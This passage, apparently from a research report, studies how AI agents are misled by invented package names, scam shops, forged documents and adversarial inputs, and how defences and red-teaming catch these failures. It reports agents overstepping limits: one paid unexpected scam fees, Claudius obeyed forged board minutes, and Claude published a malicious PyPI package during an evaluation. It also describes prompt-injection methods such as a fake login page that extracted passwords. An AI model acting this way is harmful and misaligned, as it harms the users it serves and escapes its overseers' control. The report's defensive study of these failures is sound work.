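| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% |

Several of these are their makers' cheaper models, so the strongest ones may do better. Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group.

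The agents went ahead on 28 percent of the sites that required a payment, but on only 2 percent of those that required login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

In 45 percent of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. Another described an investment with a promised return of 8,000 percent in 450 days, then clicked to continue. Agents that went ahead despite a concern most often justified doing so by citing the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

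When Wu and colleagues instead asked whether each site was a scam, the agents identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of the sites that had deceived them. This suggests that the agents often had the knowledge to avoid the scam but didn't apply it during the task. It doesn't prove that they had recognised the danger while shopping, because the question told them what to look for.

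A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points in tests with three of the models. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real made almost no difference.

The agents that Shi and colleagues tested had also been warned, but they still paid the 20 percent overcharge every time. They were older models, but the type of trick may matter more than the models' age. A scam site often looks suspicious in several ways, so a warned agent has many chances to stop. An ordinary shop with a wrong total may have only one sign of trouble, which the agent will miss unless it adds up the prices.

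Results on the open web could be worse than 11 to 35 percent. Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and they had to add at least part of that sign themselves on about half of the sites. Many real scams look normal until the goods fail to arrive. But the test put every agent directly on a scam site, so it doesn't measure how often agents would come across one during ordinary shopping.

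### Taking the first offer

A shopping agent may also deal with a seller's agent instead of a web page. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project from Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The buying agents had to find an order that maximised

customer's gain = value × fit − price

where the fit is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't.

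The buying agents could wait for several offers and compare them, but they accepted the first one 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. The strongest models showed no similar preference for businesses at the top of the search results. A seller could exploit the preference for first offers without lying, by replying quickly with a poor offer.

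It is less clear how poor the offer could be. The businesses in the search-order test were identical, and if their offers were too, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one.

Another experiment gives better evidence of harm. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, even though more results should have helped agents find better deals. The researchers suggest that longer lists brought in more unsuitable sellers, whose early offers the agents accepted. If so, an attacker could do damage just by filling the market with sellers.

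The team also added fake awards and customer reviews to some sellers' descriptions. These brought in more payments from GPT-4o and two small open models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A forged board vote

In late 2025, Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal test a vending machine run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude. Toohey (2025) reports in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* that the machine was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks.

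FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the Journal's account of another trick, in which a journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. This was not environment shaping, because the journalist told the agent what to do.

A later trick relied on forged documents. By then, a second agent called Seymour was acting as Claudius's chief executive and had ended the free promotion. According to the Journal's article, as republished by To Vima, the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a PDF stating that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. Long also forged notes of a meeting in which a board made up of people from the office's Slack channel suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and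 temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

The forgery is a borderline case. It worked by misleading the agents about who controlled the business, but the board's supposed decision was also an order, and Long gave it directly to Claudius. It is also a single anecdote, and some of the $1,000 loss came from other causes. Still, it shows a weakness in using one agent to supervise another. The supervisor, Seymour, learned of the board's supposed decision from Claudius, which the forgery had already fooled.

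### Positions that a Go program misjudges

The tricks described so far are ones that people have long used on each other. For the board game Go, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead used a computer to search for a trick that works on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an attacking program by having it play KataGo many times. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

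Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by surrounding it completely. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker wins the game by capturing it.

More computing power didn't remove the weakness, since the attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo ran 10 million steps of search before each move. Finding the weakness took a great deal of computation, but one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

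The attack on KataGo is the clearest case of environment shaping in this section, although KataGo isn't a language model, because every move was legal, Go stones can't carry instructions, and the researchers could measure the result exactly. However, the attacker had a copy of KataGo to practise against, and attackers may not have a copy of a commercial AI system.

KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions from the attack. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence on the December 2023 version. An attacker they retrained won 65 percent of its games with a new form of the ring. Another attacker instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones.

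In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, longer ring. This attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo searched 16 times as much as in the earlier test.

The second defence alternated many times between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

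These results are for versions of KataGo that are now more than two years old. They show some progress, since 56 and 65 percent are well below the original 97. But each round of training protected KataGo better against the examples it had seen than against the general idea behind them. An agent trained on a fixed collection of dark patterns could have the same problem.

Researchers have since applied this kind of search to web agents. Cuvin and colleagues carried out a single round of it when they let an agent try each page and then strengthened the trick. Automated red-teaming repeats this process many times.

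### Traffic cones on robotaxis

Some decoys require no computation. In July 2023, a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel demonstrated in a TikTok video that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a driverless taxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Mission Local (2023) followed four members on July 8, the group's fourth such night in a week, as they cycled around the city with cones in their baskets and reached three cars.

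The group was protesting against a plan to let Waymo and Cruise carry passengers at all hours. The state regulator approved the plan in August by three votes to one. An organiser told NPR that the group thought a cone on a driverless car was "a funny image that could captivate people".

According to the same report on KQED, neither company responded to questions about why the cones worked. The cars may have taken the cone as a sign of roadworks, or the cone may have blocked a sensor. The cars may also have been following a rule to stop whenever something unexpected was on them. In that case, they were correct to stop, and the weakness was that anyone could trigger the rule on purpose. An empty car also has no driver to get out and remove the cone.

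The cones resemble the knocked-over stop sign that Gilmer and colleagues describe, but physical decoys like these are hard to scale. The protesters needed a cone for every car they wanted to stop. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time, and Cruise had up to 300 at night until the state ordered it to halve its fleet. A slopsquatter, by contrast, can register one name and reach everyone whose model recommends it.

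### Decoys that protect websites

Website owners can also use decoys against programs that copy their pages without permission. In March 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a free feature that leads such programs into a maze of AI-generated pages. According to *Scraping the Web?*, the feature adds links that human visitors can't see, along with instructions that keep search engines and other authorised crawlers away from them. An unauthorised crawler that follows one of the links finds pages about science that are unrelated to the website. The pages are factual, so they should do little harm if they end up in a model's training data.

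The maze is meant to waste the crawler's time and computing power. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*, Cloudflare says that blocking a crawler outright warns its operator, who then changes tactics. The maze is also meant to identify crawlers, since a visitor who follows several invisible links is unlikely to be human. Cloudflare uses records of these visits to train its bot-detection systems.

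The evidence that these decoys work comes mainly from Cloudflare, which calls the data valuable. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, shows that the company still offers the feature, but doesn't report how many crawlers it catches or how much of their resources it wastes. A proper test would turn the feature on for some websites and off for similar ones, then compare how many real pages the crawlers copied.

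Crawler operators can adapt too, for example by ignoring links that a person couldn't see or by limiting how many pages they take from one site. The decoys could also catch unintended visitors, such as a shopping agent that reads a page's code and might follow an invisible link. An agent that relies on screenshots wouldn't see the link.

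## Tests of defences

Researchers have tested defences for most of the stages between a model's wrong answer and a harmful installation. In the exposure formula, changes to the model lower *p*, checks before installation lower *a*, and registry rules lower *h*.

### Training a model to stop inventing names

The 2024 baseline study also tried fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Two open models trained on answers without invented packages invented far fewer packages but became much worse at programming. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method called adaptive unlearning.

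The model first answers a set of programming requests and lists the packages its code needs. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list. The model then trains on its own answers, with the aim of making this sum as small as possible:

loss = 1.00 × *L*(real names) + 1.25 × *L*(invented names) + 1.00 × *L*(other text)

The first term of the training loss falls as real package names become more likely, and the second falls as invented ones become less likely. The third keeps the rest of the text close to what the model would have written anyway. Without it, an early version lost much of its coding ability. Once a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle repeats with the new wording, so that the training doesn't just suppress a name for one exact question.

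The figures for ordinary fine-tuning in the table below come from *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The coding scores come from four benchmarks for unlearning but only one for fine-tuning, so the useful comparison is between each method's scores before and after.

| Method and model | Invented share of packages | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek 7B | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0 → 68.6 |
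| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek 16B | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek 6.7B | 16.1% → 2.7% | 72.6 → 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning, CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 10.3% | 18.3 → 4.3 |

Unlearning clearly does less damage, but the test was narrow. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 requests that produced many invented names, then tested on 40 that ChatGPT had written by rewording the same 20. The results show that the effect persists when requests are reworded, but not that it extends to programming tasks absent from the training.

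The change may also be less precise than "surgical", the paper's word for it. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's word choices have moved, was 1.42 for the smaller model on questions about packages and 0.08 on code. But it was 0.99 on general instructions, which have nothing to do with packages.

The saved copy of PyPI is a more serious problem. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup finds it, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and point out that nothing in the process would reveal it. They recommend checking the copy for hostile packages before training.

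Without an audit, the method could increase exposure while appearing to work. It would lower *p* for names that nobody holds, where *h* is zero, and raise *p* for names that attackers hold. The measured error rate would still fall, because a test against the same list counts the attackers' packages as real. Few names are affected so far, since outsiders registered only about 1 percent of Churilov's invented names within six months. A developer could exclude names that attackers took from the model's answers by using a list from before that model's release, but training on an old list would also teach the model to avoid every genuine package published since.

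### Blocking invented names as the model writes

PackMonitor restricts what a model can write without changing the model itself. Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. Only after the model writes "pip install" in a block of code does PackMonitor step in, setting the probability to zero for any token that can't continue a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry on the list.

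Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024. It reduced the share of invented packages among the models' recommendations from 3.3 to 8.4 percent down to zero. The zero follows from the design, because the researchers checked the names against the same list that PackMonitor enforces. Answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer, an increase of 7 to 28 percent.

When PackMonitor stops a model from finishing an invented package name, the model must name some other package, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the replacement suits the task. The replacement could even be an attacker's package, since PackMonitor's list of allowed names includes everything on PyPI. Scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, didn't change, but its problems call for short self-contained functions, so PackMonitor would rarely have had anything to block.

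PackMonitor also covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers, and such commands were rare in the 2024 study's output. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on coding agents or on files that list a project's packages. Such a filter needs access to the token probabilities, so only whoever runs the model can add it.

### Retrieval and self-review

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that need no retraining, using the eight small models and 4,000 tasks described earlier. Retrieval, which looks up five packages in the registry and adds information about them to the request, worked best. It cut the average share of invented packages from 29.7 to 18.1 percent. Self-review, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times, cut the share only to 25.6 percent, no better than always choosing the most likely token.

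Retrieval reduced the invented share by 10.7 percentage points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust, but in JavaScript the share rose for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 points on average. Djire and colleagues suspect that the index of npm packages or the retrieval settings caused the increase. The average across languages doesn't show it, and a company that tested retrieval only in Python would miss it too.

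Some methods that adjust token probabilities increased the share of recommended packages that were invented. DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers, raised the overall average to 38 percent. In every language, more than 80 percent of the packages that the smallest DeepSeek model recommended were invented.

The ranking changed when the requests contained made-up package names. Retrieval or self-review then did best in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Retrieval cut one Gemma model's rate of invented packages in Python from 77.2 to 11.4 percent. But even with the best defence, 62.4 percent of the Ruby packages that Llama recommended were invented. Methods that only adjust probabilities don't check whether a package exists, so a made-up name in the request can make the model more likely to recommend it.

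A model can also lower its error rate by recommending fewer packages or irrelevant ones. Djire and colleagues therefore scored whether the recommendations suited the task, and found that always choosing the most likely token gave the best balance between avoiding invented names and making suitable recommendations. When they asked for complete programs instead of lists, self-review produced more invented names as well as more real ones. They did not test retrieval on complete programs.

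Retrieval also has a weakness that the experiment didn't cover. Publishers write their own package descriptions, so retrieval could put bait like PromptMink's directly into the model's input.

### Searching before fetching

Spira and colleagues propose that agents should have to search for a repository or skill before they fetch it. Searching is currently optional for many agents. The evidence is that models generally got far fewer addresses wrong in Cursor's command-line tool, where they usually searched first, than in Gemini CLI. The two products differ in other ways too, so a better test would compare the same agent with and without the search step.

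A search adds a little time to each fetch, and it helps only if the agent reads the results correctly, which Cursor didn't always do in Park's test. Requiring searches would also make agents read more of the web, giving attackers more chances to mislead them with planted pages or injected instructions.

### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

The simplest check when installing a package is to look up its name in the registry and stop if it isn't there. This lets some wrong packages through and rejects some correct code.

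A simple lookup can't stop a package name that an attacker has registered, though people other than attackers also hold such names. Half of the recommendations that Raj and Sahu flagged were already on PyPI, or 38 percent without the repeated flags for "pil". Nobody has audited these packages, so the figures measure how often the lookup and the detector disagree, not how often an attack would succeed.

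A lookup can accept the wrong package even when there is no attacker. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py, but a lookup of "tabula" finds an old table-formatting package and reports no error.

The opposite error, flagging a valid import as invented, comes mostly from module names that differ from their package names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) examined 1,134 programs that six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written for ordinary Python tasks. Every import that a plain lookup failed to find was a correct module name from one of two popular packages, opencv-python and python-dateutil. After the researchers added a table matching 15 such module names to their packages, no invented names remained. Most of the tasks involve well-known libraries, so the result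 doesn't contradict the higher rates of invented names that Churilov found.

Raj and Sahu's system also gave up on many requests. The share fell from 57 percent in one version to 30 percent in the next, mainly because they had added a table of 24 pairs of module and package names. The system consults the table only when PyPI lacks the name. If it consulted the table first, an attacker could register a package under a familiar module name, and the system would accept it because the name was in the table.

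### Judging a package by its record

Registries record a package's age, releases and author, and often a link to its source code. A detector can use these details to flag a package that would pass a simple lookup.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, but a one-line rule that flagged only packages with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link did just as well. This makes the defence easy to implement but also easy to defeat, because anyone can add a GitHub link. They didn't test packages with faked details, and they warn that their classifier may flag a genuine new package as suspicious for months.

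Hillah and colleagues give each warning a probability instead of a yes or no. For a package that is less than 180 days old and names no author, the probability that something is wrong is

(3 + *t*) / (10 + *t* + *f*)

where *t* and *f* are the numbers of earlier warnings of this type that reviewers found to be true and false. It starts at 0.30, and 20 false alarms would lower it to 0.10. A company could have a person review anything above 0.20 and block only what exceeds 0.90. The starting value is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement.

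Hillah and colleagues tested this on another 600 programs, written in response to requests for obscure or made-up libraries. The rules about age and authorship added ten warnings to the 225 from the registry lookup, and the share of correct warnings fell from 95.6 to 91.5 percent. All ten were about two real packages named in the requests, and the researchers don't claim that either is malicious. The test shows that the rules flag new packages with sparse records, but not that they detect attacks.

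*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that a security company uses on six package registries. It looks for names that resemble those of popular packages in spelling or meaning, then applies rules about each package's purpose, maintainers, documentation and updates. A language model applies some of the rules. Checking a package takes 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.12 seconds for an earlier tool that looked only at names.

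The paper reports that false positives fell from 77 to 13 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The 77 percent is the share of harmless packages in a sample of those the earlier tool had flagged. ConfuGuard flagged 152 packages from that sample, and the researchers had judged 72 of them harmless, so the comparable figure is 47 percent, which is still a large improvement. ConfuGuard also missed 56 packages that the researchers thought were probably meant for later attacks.

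In its first three months of use, it still left people with much work to do. Analysts confirmed 301 threats among 1,561 flagged packages. Of these threats, only 63 were malware, while 230 had misleading names but had not yet turned malicious. Another 37,266 packages were awaiting review. One customer complained that a false warning had harmed its reputation, and the company then exempted its customers' packages.

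Jiang and colleagues exclude attacks whose names don't resemble a known package. This leaves out much of slopsquatting, since almost half of the invented Python names in the 2024 study were at least six character changes away from any real one. ConfuGuard's comparison of meanings might catch some of these.

### Approved lists and waiting periods

An approved list allows an agent to install only packages that somebody has already accepted. An attacker gains nothing by registering an invented name, because the name isn't on the list. The list would also exclude "tabula" unless a reviewer made the same mistake as the model. PackMonitor would offer a much stronger guarantee with such a list. Liu and colleagues mention this option but tested only the full PyPI list.

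A company that keeps a list of approved packages has to review every new one, and developers have to wait for the review. A list of approved names also doesn't help when an attacker takes over a package already on it, as happened with axios. Approving specific versions would help with that, but it would require more reviewing.

A waiting period takes fewer resources. The installer refuses anything published within, say, the last week, which gives security companies time to find malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and found that most contained malware from the first day. In 32 of them (13.3 percent), the attacker added it at least five days after the first release, so a five-day wait counted from that release would have ended by the time the malware arrived. The wait should therefore restart with each new version, although this also delays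 urgent security fixes unless the company allows exceptions.

These figures measure when attackers added malware, not how soon anyone noticed it. The first PhantomRaven packages appeared in August 2025, and 80 were still available in October, so a one-week wait would have given little protection against them. A slopsquatter can also wait before adding malware, because keeping a package name is free.

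### What registries can do, and who does the work

A registry can block a name before anyone registers it. PyPI's rules already blocked 68 of the 109 Python names that Churilov sent to its security team. Such rules probably work best for names that several models produce, which are often close to real ones, and less well for names that don't resemble a real one.

A security hold like npm's is placed after an attack, so it stops later attackers from using the name but doesn't help earlier victims. The placeholder also lets the install command succeed, so the wrong name can remain in code and documentation, as the name of Lanyado's empty package did in Alibaba's instructions. Trying to install a prohibited name still produces an error, so the user or agent can see that something is wrong.

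Registries, researchers and companies can also reserve the names that models invent before attackers register them. They can't reserve them all, and each reservation takes a plausible name away from honest developers. But a short list would cover many of the cases in which a model invents a name, because the names that all five of Churilov's models invented came up so often. The list would need updating as new models came out.

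Most of this work falls on registries and outside researchers, although the errors come from AI companies' products and those companies are better placed to find the names early. A survey like Churilov's is cheap enough that a developer could run one before releasing a model and send the most common names to the registries. That would help only if the registry was willing to act. GitHub, for example, considers it normal to register an available name.

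### Domains, web pages and decoys

Unlearning, PackMonitor and existence checks all depend on a complete list of packages. Spracklen and colleagues expect unlearning to work for other things a computer can check, such as bibliographic references or formal proofs, but not for open-ended factual claims.

Defences for packages carry over only partly to domains. Public records show whether somebody has registered a domain, but not whether the owner is honest, so an existence check fails just as it does for packages. Approved lists can work for a narrow purpose, such as limiting a payment agent to the websites of known suppliers. Age checks also carry over, and Unit 42's advance warnings suggest that defenders could watch likely names before anyone registers them. Reserving domains is harder to sustain than reserving package names, because the brand owner has to pay for every domain each year.

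No one can list every true statement on the web, and block lists miss some bad sites, as GDI's test with one suggests. Requiring a model to search doesn't help either, because searching is how it finds planted pages.

Decoys are harder still, because a misleading page or a losing position can consist entirely of legitimate parts. Training on known examples offers limited protection, since new attackers beat the defended Go programs. Limits on what an agent can do are more promising, because they don't require it to recognise the trick. A shopping agent might need the user's approval for any new shop or unexpected fee. Software outside the model should enforce such limits, since some of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested treated a spending limit as permission to pay. This software could also add up the prices, shipping and tax before the agent pays, to catch the inflated bills that fooled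 every agent in Shi and colleagues' test.

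## Whether red-teaming finds these failures

A developer has little reason to adopt these defences before learning that its model needs them. One way to find out is red-teaming, which *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, though it adds that the term's meaning for AI is still fuzzy. Collecting the package names a model invents fits that description. However, most published red-teaming of agents tests whether the agent obeys an attacker's instructions, and an environment-shaping attack contains none.

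### Hostile prompts and injected text

The simplest red-teaming method is to ask a model for something it should refuse. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. In one test, Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious coding requests, such as for help with malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. The model refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4 percent of the permitted ones. The danger in this test comes from the user, whereas in slopsquatting the user asks for something harmless and is the victim.

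Tests of prompt injection come closer, because they give the agent a harmless task and hide the attack in material that its tools return. AgentDojo, an early test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich, has four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. NIST's *Technical Blog* explains that the hidden text tries to direct the agent to a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes that task.

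NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them worked 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent. The model is long out of date, but the results show why testing only with a fixed list of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

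CAISI also added a malicious task in which the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address. A slopsquatted package does the same kind of harm, but the agent in CAISI's test runs the program because it follows an injected instruction. A model that ignored every injected instruction would pass this test and could still install a malicious package whose name it had invented.

### Simulated websites

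Newer tests run an agent on working copies of websites. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for prompt injections automatically. It first runs the agent on a harmless task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It then picks a place where an ordinary user could post text, such as a comment, and has a language model write and revise the instruction that will appear there. It runs the whole task again, and another model judges whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the system changes the wording or the place.

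The team tested this on four web applications: a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database management tool. They made 100 runs, five for each of 20 combinations of application, malicious goal, model and agent software. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 71 runs and completed it in 44. The paper reports 44 distinct attacks, but its tables show that this is the total number of successful runs. Current products may do much better, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and none of the agents had a dedicated defence against prompt injection.

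Searching for new attacks succeeded more often than reusing old ones. In a comparison on three of the applications, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for fixed templates from an earlier test suite.

One of MUZZLE's attacks resembles environment shaping. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 hesitated when an injected instruction told them directly to reveal a user's password. MUZZLE therefore presented the request as a verification step needed to finish the task and sent the agent to a fake login page. The GPT-4o agent submitted the user's name and password in four of five runs. The fake page exploits an agent's habit of treating a login form as a routine step, but the agent reaches the page because of text the attacker injected into the forum. To isolate the habit, a tester would have to put the page where the agent would arrive without injected instructions, as Wu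 and colleagues did with their scam sites.

On the code-hosting site, an agent called Agent-E completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for BrowserUse, which uses a single model for everything. Agent-E has a planner that hands each step to a second component and is told only whether the step succeeded. Syros and colleagues argue that the planner therefore can't detect when an attacker has taken over the second component. The result probably applies to environment-shaping attacks too, because a planner like this that delegated an installation would never receive the package's name.

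*Conartist* (November 2026) extends this kind of adaptive testing to agents that operate a whole computer. It too studies prompt injection, but with the attack spread over several steps, and it uses an adapted version of MUZZLE for comparison.

### What system cards and government tests report

AI companies publish system cards describing how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages, and its table of contents has no heading for invented package or domain names. Its section on agents covers malicious use and prompt injection. For prompt injection, Anthropic measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction while the model writes code, uses tools, operates a computer or browses the web.

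These tests are demanding. One of them uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1 percent of the time. Another test uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. One version of Shade succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts, and a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer succeeded in 56.87 percent. Anthropic's filters for injected instructions cut the second figure to 12.8 percent. (All the successes of the stronger version came from requests that safeguards had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.)

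Those filters would have nothing to flag when a model invents a package name, as in the "sheet!mender" example. Anthropic also has a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The classifier might stop a bad installation, but a test made of injected instructions can't show whether it would.

The closest measurement elsewhere in the card covers factual questions that the model answers from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A willingness to guess could also lead a model to invent package names, but the score doesn't measure how often that happens or whether an agent would look up the name first.

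Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also lists its tests of agents as malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on package registries, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But that section concerns the model's propensity to publish harmful content there, so it treats the model as a possible attacker rather than a target.

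CAISI's published tests of agents have a similar focus. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest, run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. All the attacks were prompt injections. Neither of the two NIST posts reports how often a model invents a package or domain name.

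CAISI may broaden its tests. MeriTalk reports that the centre has asked companies how they measure the security of agents, and that its request mentions hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits". Slopsquatting could count as one of the "other exploits", though that phrase is broad enough to include almost anything.

Developers may measure how often their models invent package names without publishing the results, and Anthropic's cards don't cover other companies' testing. But a test of whether a model follows strangers' instructions doesn't measure how often it invents package names, so customers can't learn that rate from the results.

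### Why a test can miss an invented name

The clearest reason red-teaming can miss these failures is how the tests define a successful attack. MUZZLE's judge records an attack as a failure if the agent ignored the malicious instruction and carried on with its original task. An agent that installs a slopsquatted package is also carrying on with its original task, so the judge would record that attack as a failure too.

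The designers chose this, and the method doesn't require it. MUZZLE also lets a tester specify a fact that would prove the harm, such as an error message where a deleted project used to be. A tester could instead check which packages the agent had installed, which would work whether or not anybody had given the agent an instruction. The benchmarks of dark patterns and scam websites already judge an agent by what it does.

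Red-teaming can also miss these failures when testers use only hostile prompts. Churilov found invented package names in 2 to 3 percent of answers to ordinary programming requests, which a tester looking for misuse has no reason to send. Anthropic included 61 permitted requests in its coding test but scored whether the model helped, so an answer containing an invented package could count as a success. Writing prompts that provoke invented names would not be enough either. In Raj and Sahu's test, such prompts caused far more failures than everyday ones, but an attacker wants the names that everyday requests produce.

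Output that looks correct is a smaller obstacle to red-teaming. A person reading generated code may well accept a plausible package name, but a program can check thousands of names against a registry. A language model acting as the judge is more likely to miss an invented name. In Churilov's study, models from four companies invented the same 104 names, so a judge that relies on memory might accept a name for the same reason the tested model produced it.

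Somebody may register an invented name months after the test, and better grading can't solve this problem. Testers can partly address it by keeping the names and checking the registries again, as Churilov and Unit 42 did. Nobody can do this with a report that gives only an error rate.

The test environment can also hide the danger. MUZZLE runs in The Zoo, a closed network of imitation web applications. In a closed network without a package registry, every installation fails, whichever package the agent chooses. Adding a copy of a real registry would help, but trying to install a package with an invented name would still only produce an error. The test would then reproduce only the harmless part of the "sheet!mender" example, before an attacker claims the name.

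Connecting the agent to the real registry would be risky, as shown by the malicious package that Claude published on PyPI, described earlier. AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* lists the incident under July 30, 2026, and says that it happened during an evaluation that Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular. Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also described recklessness in Claude's behaviour, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

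A private registry would avoid both problems. Testers could fill it with copies of the genuine packages, add harmless ones under names that the model tends to invent, and record which of them the agent installs. Strangers couldn't download the test packages, and the agent couldn't publish anything publicly. The Zoo already connects several applications within one network, so a registry could be added to it. The test would show how an agent behaves when someone has registered an invented name, but not how likely someone is to register one.

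### What a clean result rules out

Even a test that looks for the right failure may be too small to find it. Suppose that a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3 percent. If people then send the model 10 million requests of the same kind, a test that found no failures is compatible with anything from zero to about 30,000 failures, though it doesn't show that 30,000 is likely.

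Invented names in general are common enough that a developer who sends ordinary requests and checks the names in the answers will quickly learn whether the model has the problem. The lowest rate among the models in Churilov's study was 2.15 percent of answers. At that rate, 1,000 similar requests would produce about 21 answers with an invented name, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a billion.

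Finding a particular name takes much longer. On average, each of Churilov's 104 shared names came up about 1.8 times in 10,000 package mentions. If the names were equally common, a test with 1,000 mentions would have about a one-in-six chance of including any given one, and would find around 17 of the 104. A name that appears once in 100,000 mentions would come up about 100 times in 10 million, but a tester would need about 300,000 mentions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

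A name rare enough to escape a large test is also hard for an attacker to find by questioning the model, and fewer users will encounter it. The attacker has the advantage of needing only one useful name, while a developer wants to find them all. But a developer has cheaper access to the model and may have records of what users ask, so it should be able to find most of the frequent names first.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded when its strongest safeguards were on. Treating these as 1,100 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.27 percent. Without those safeguards, however, 29 attempts succeeded, and they were clustered in ten environments. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 26 environments would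 have had at least one success.

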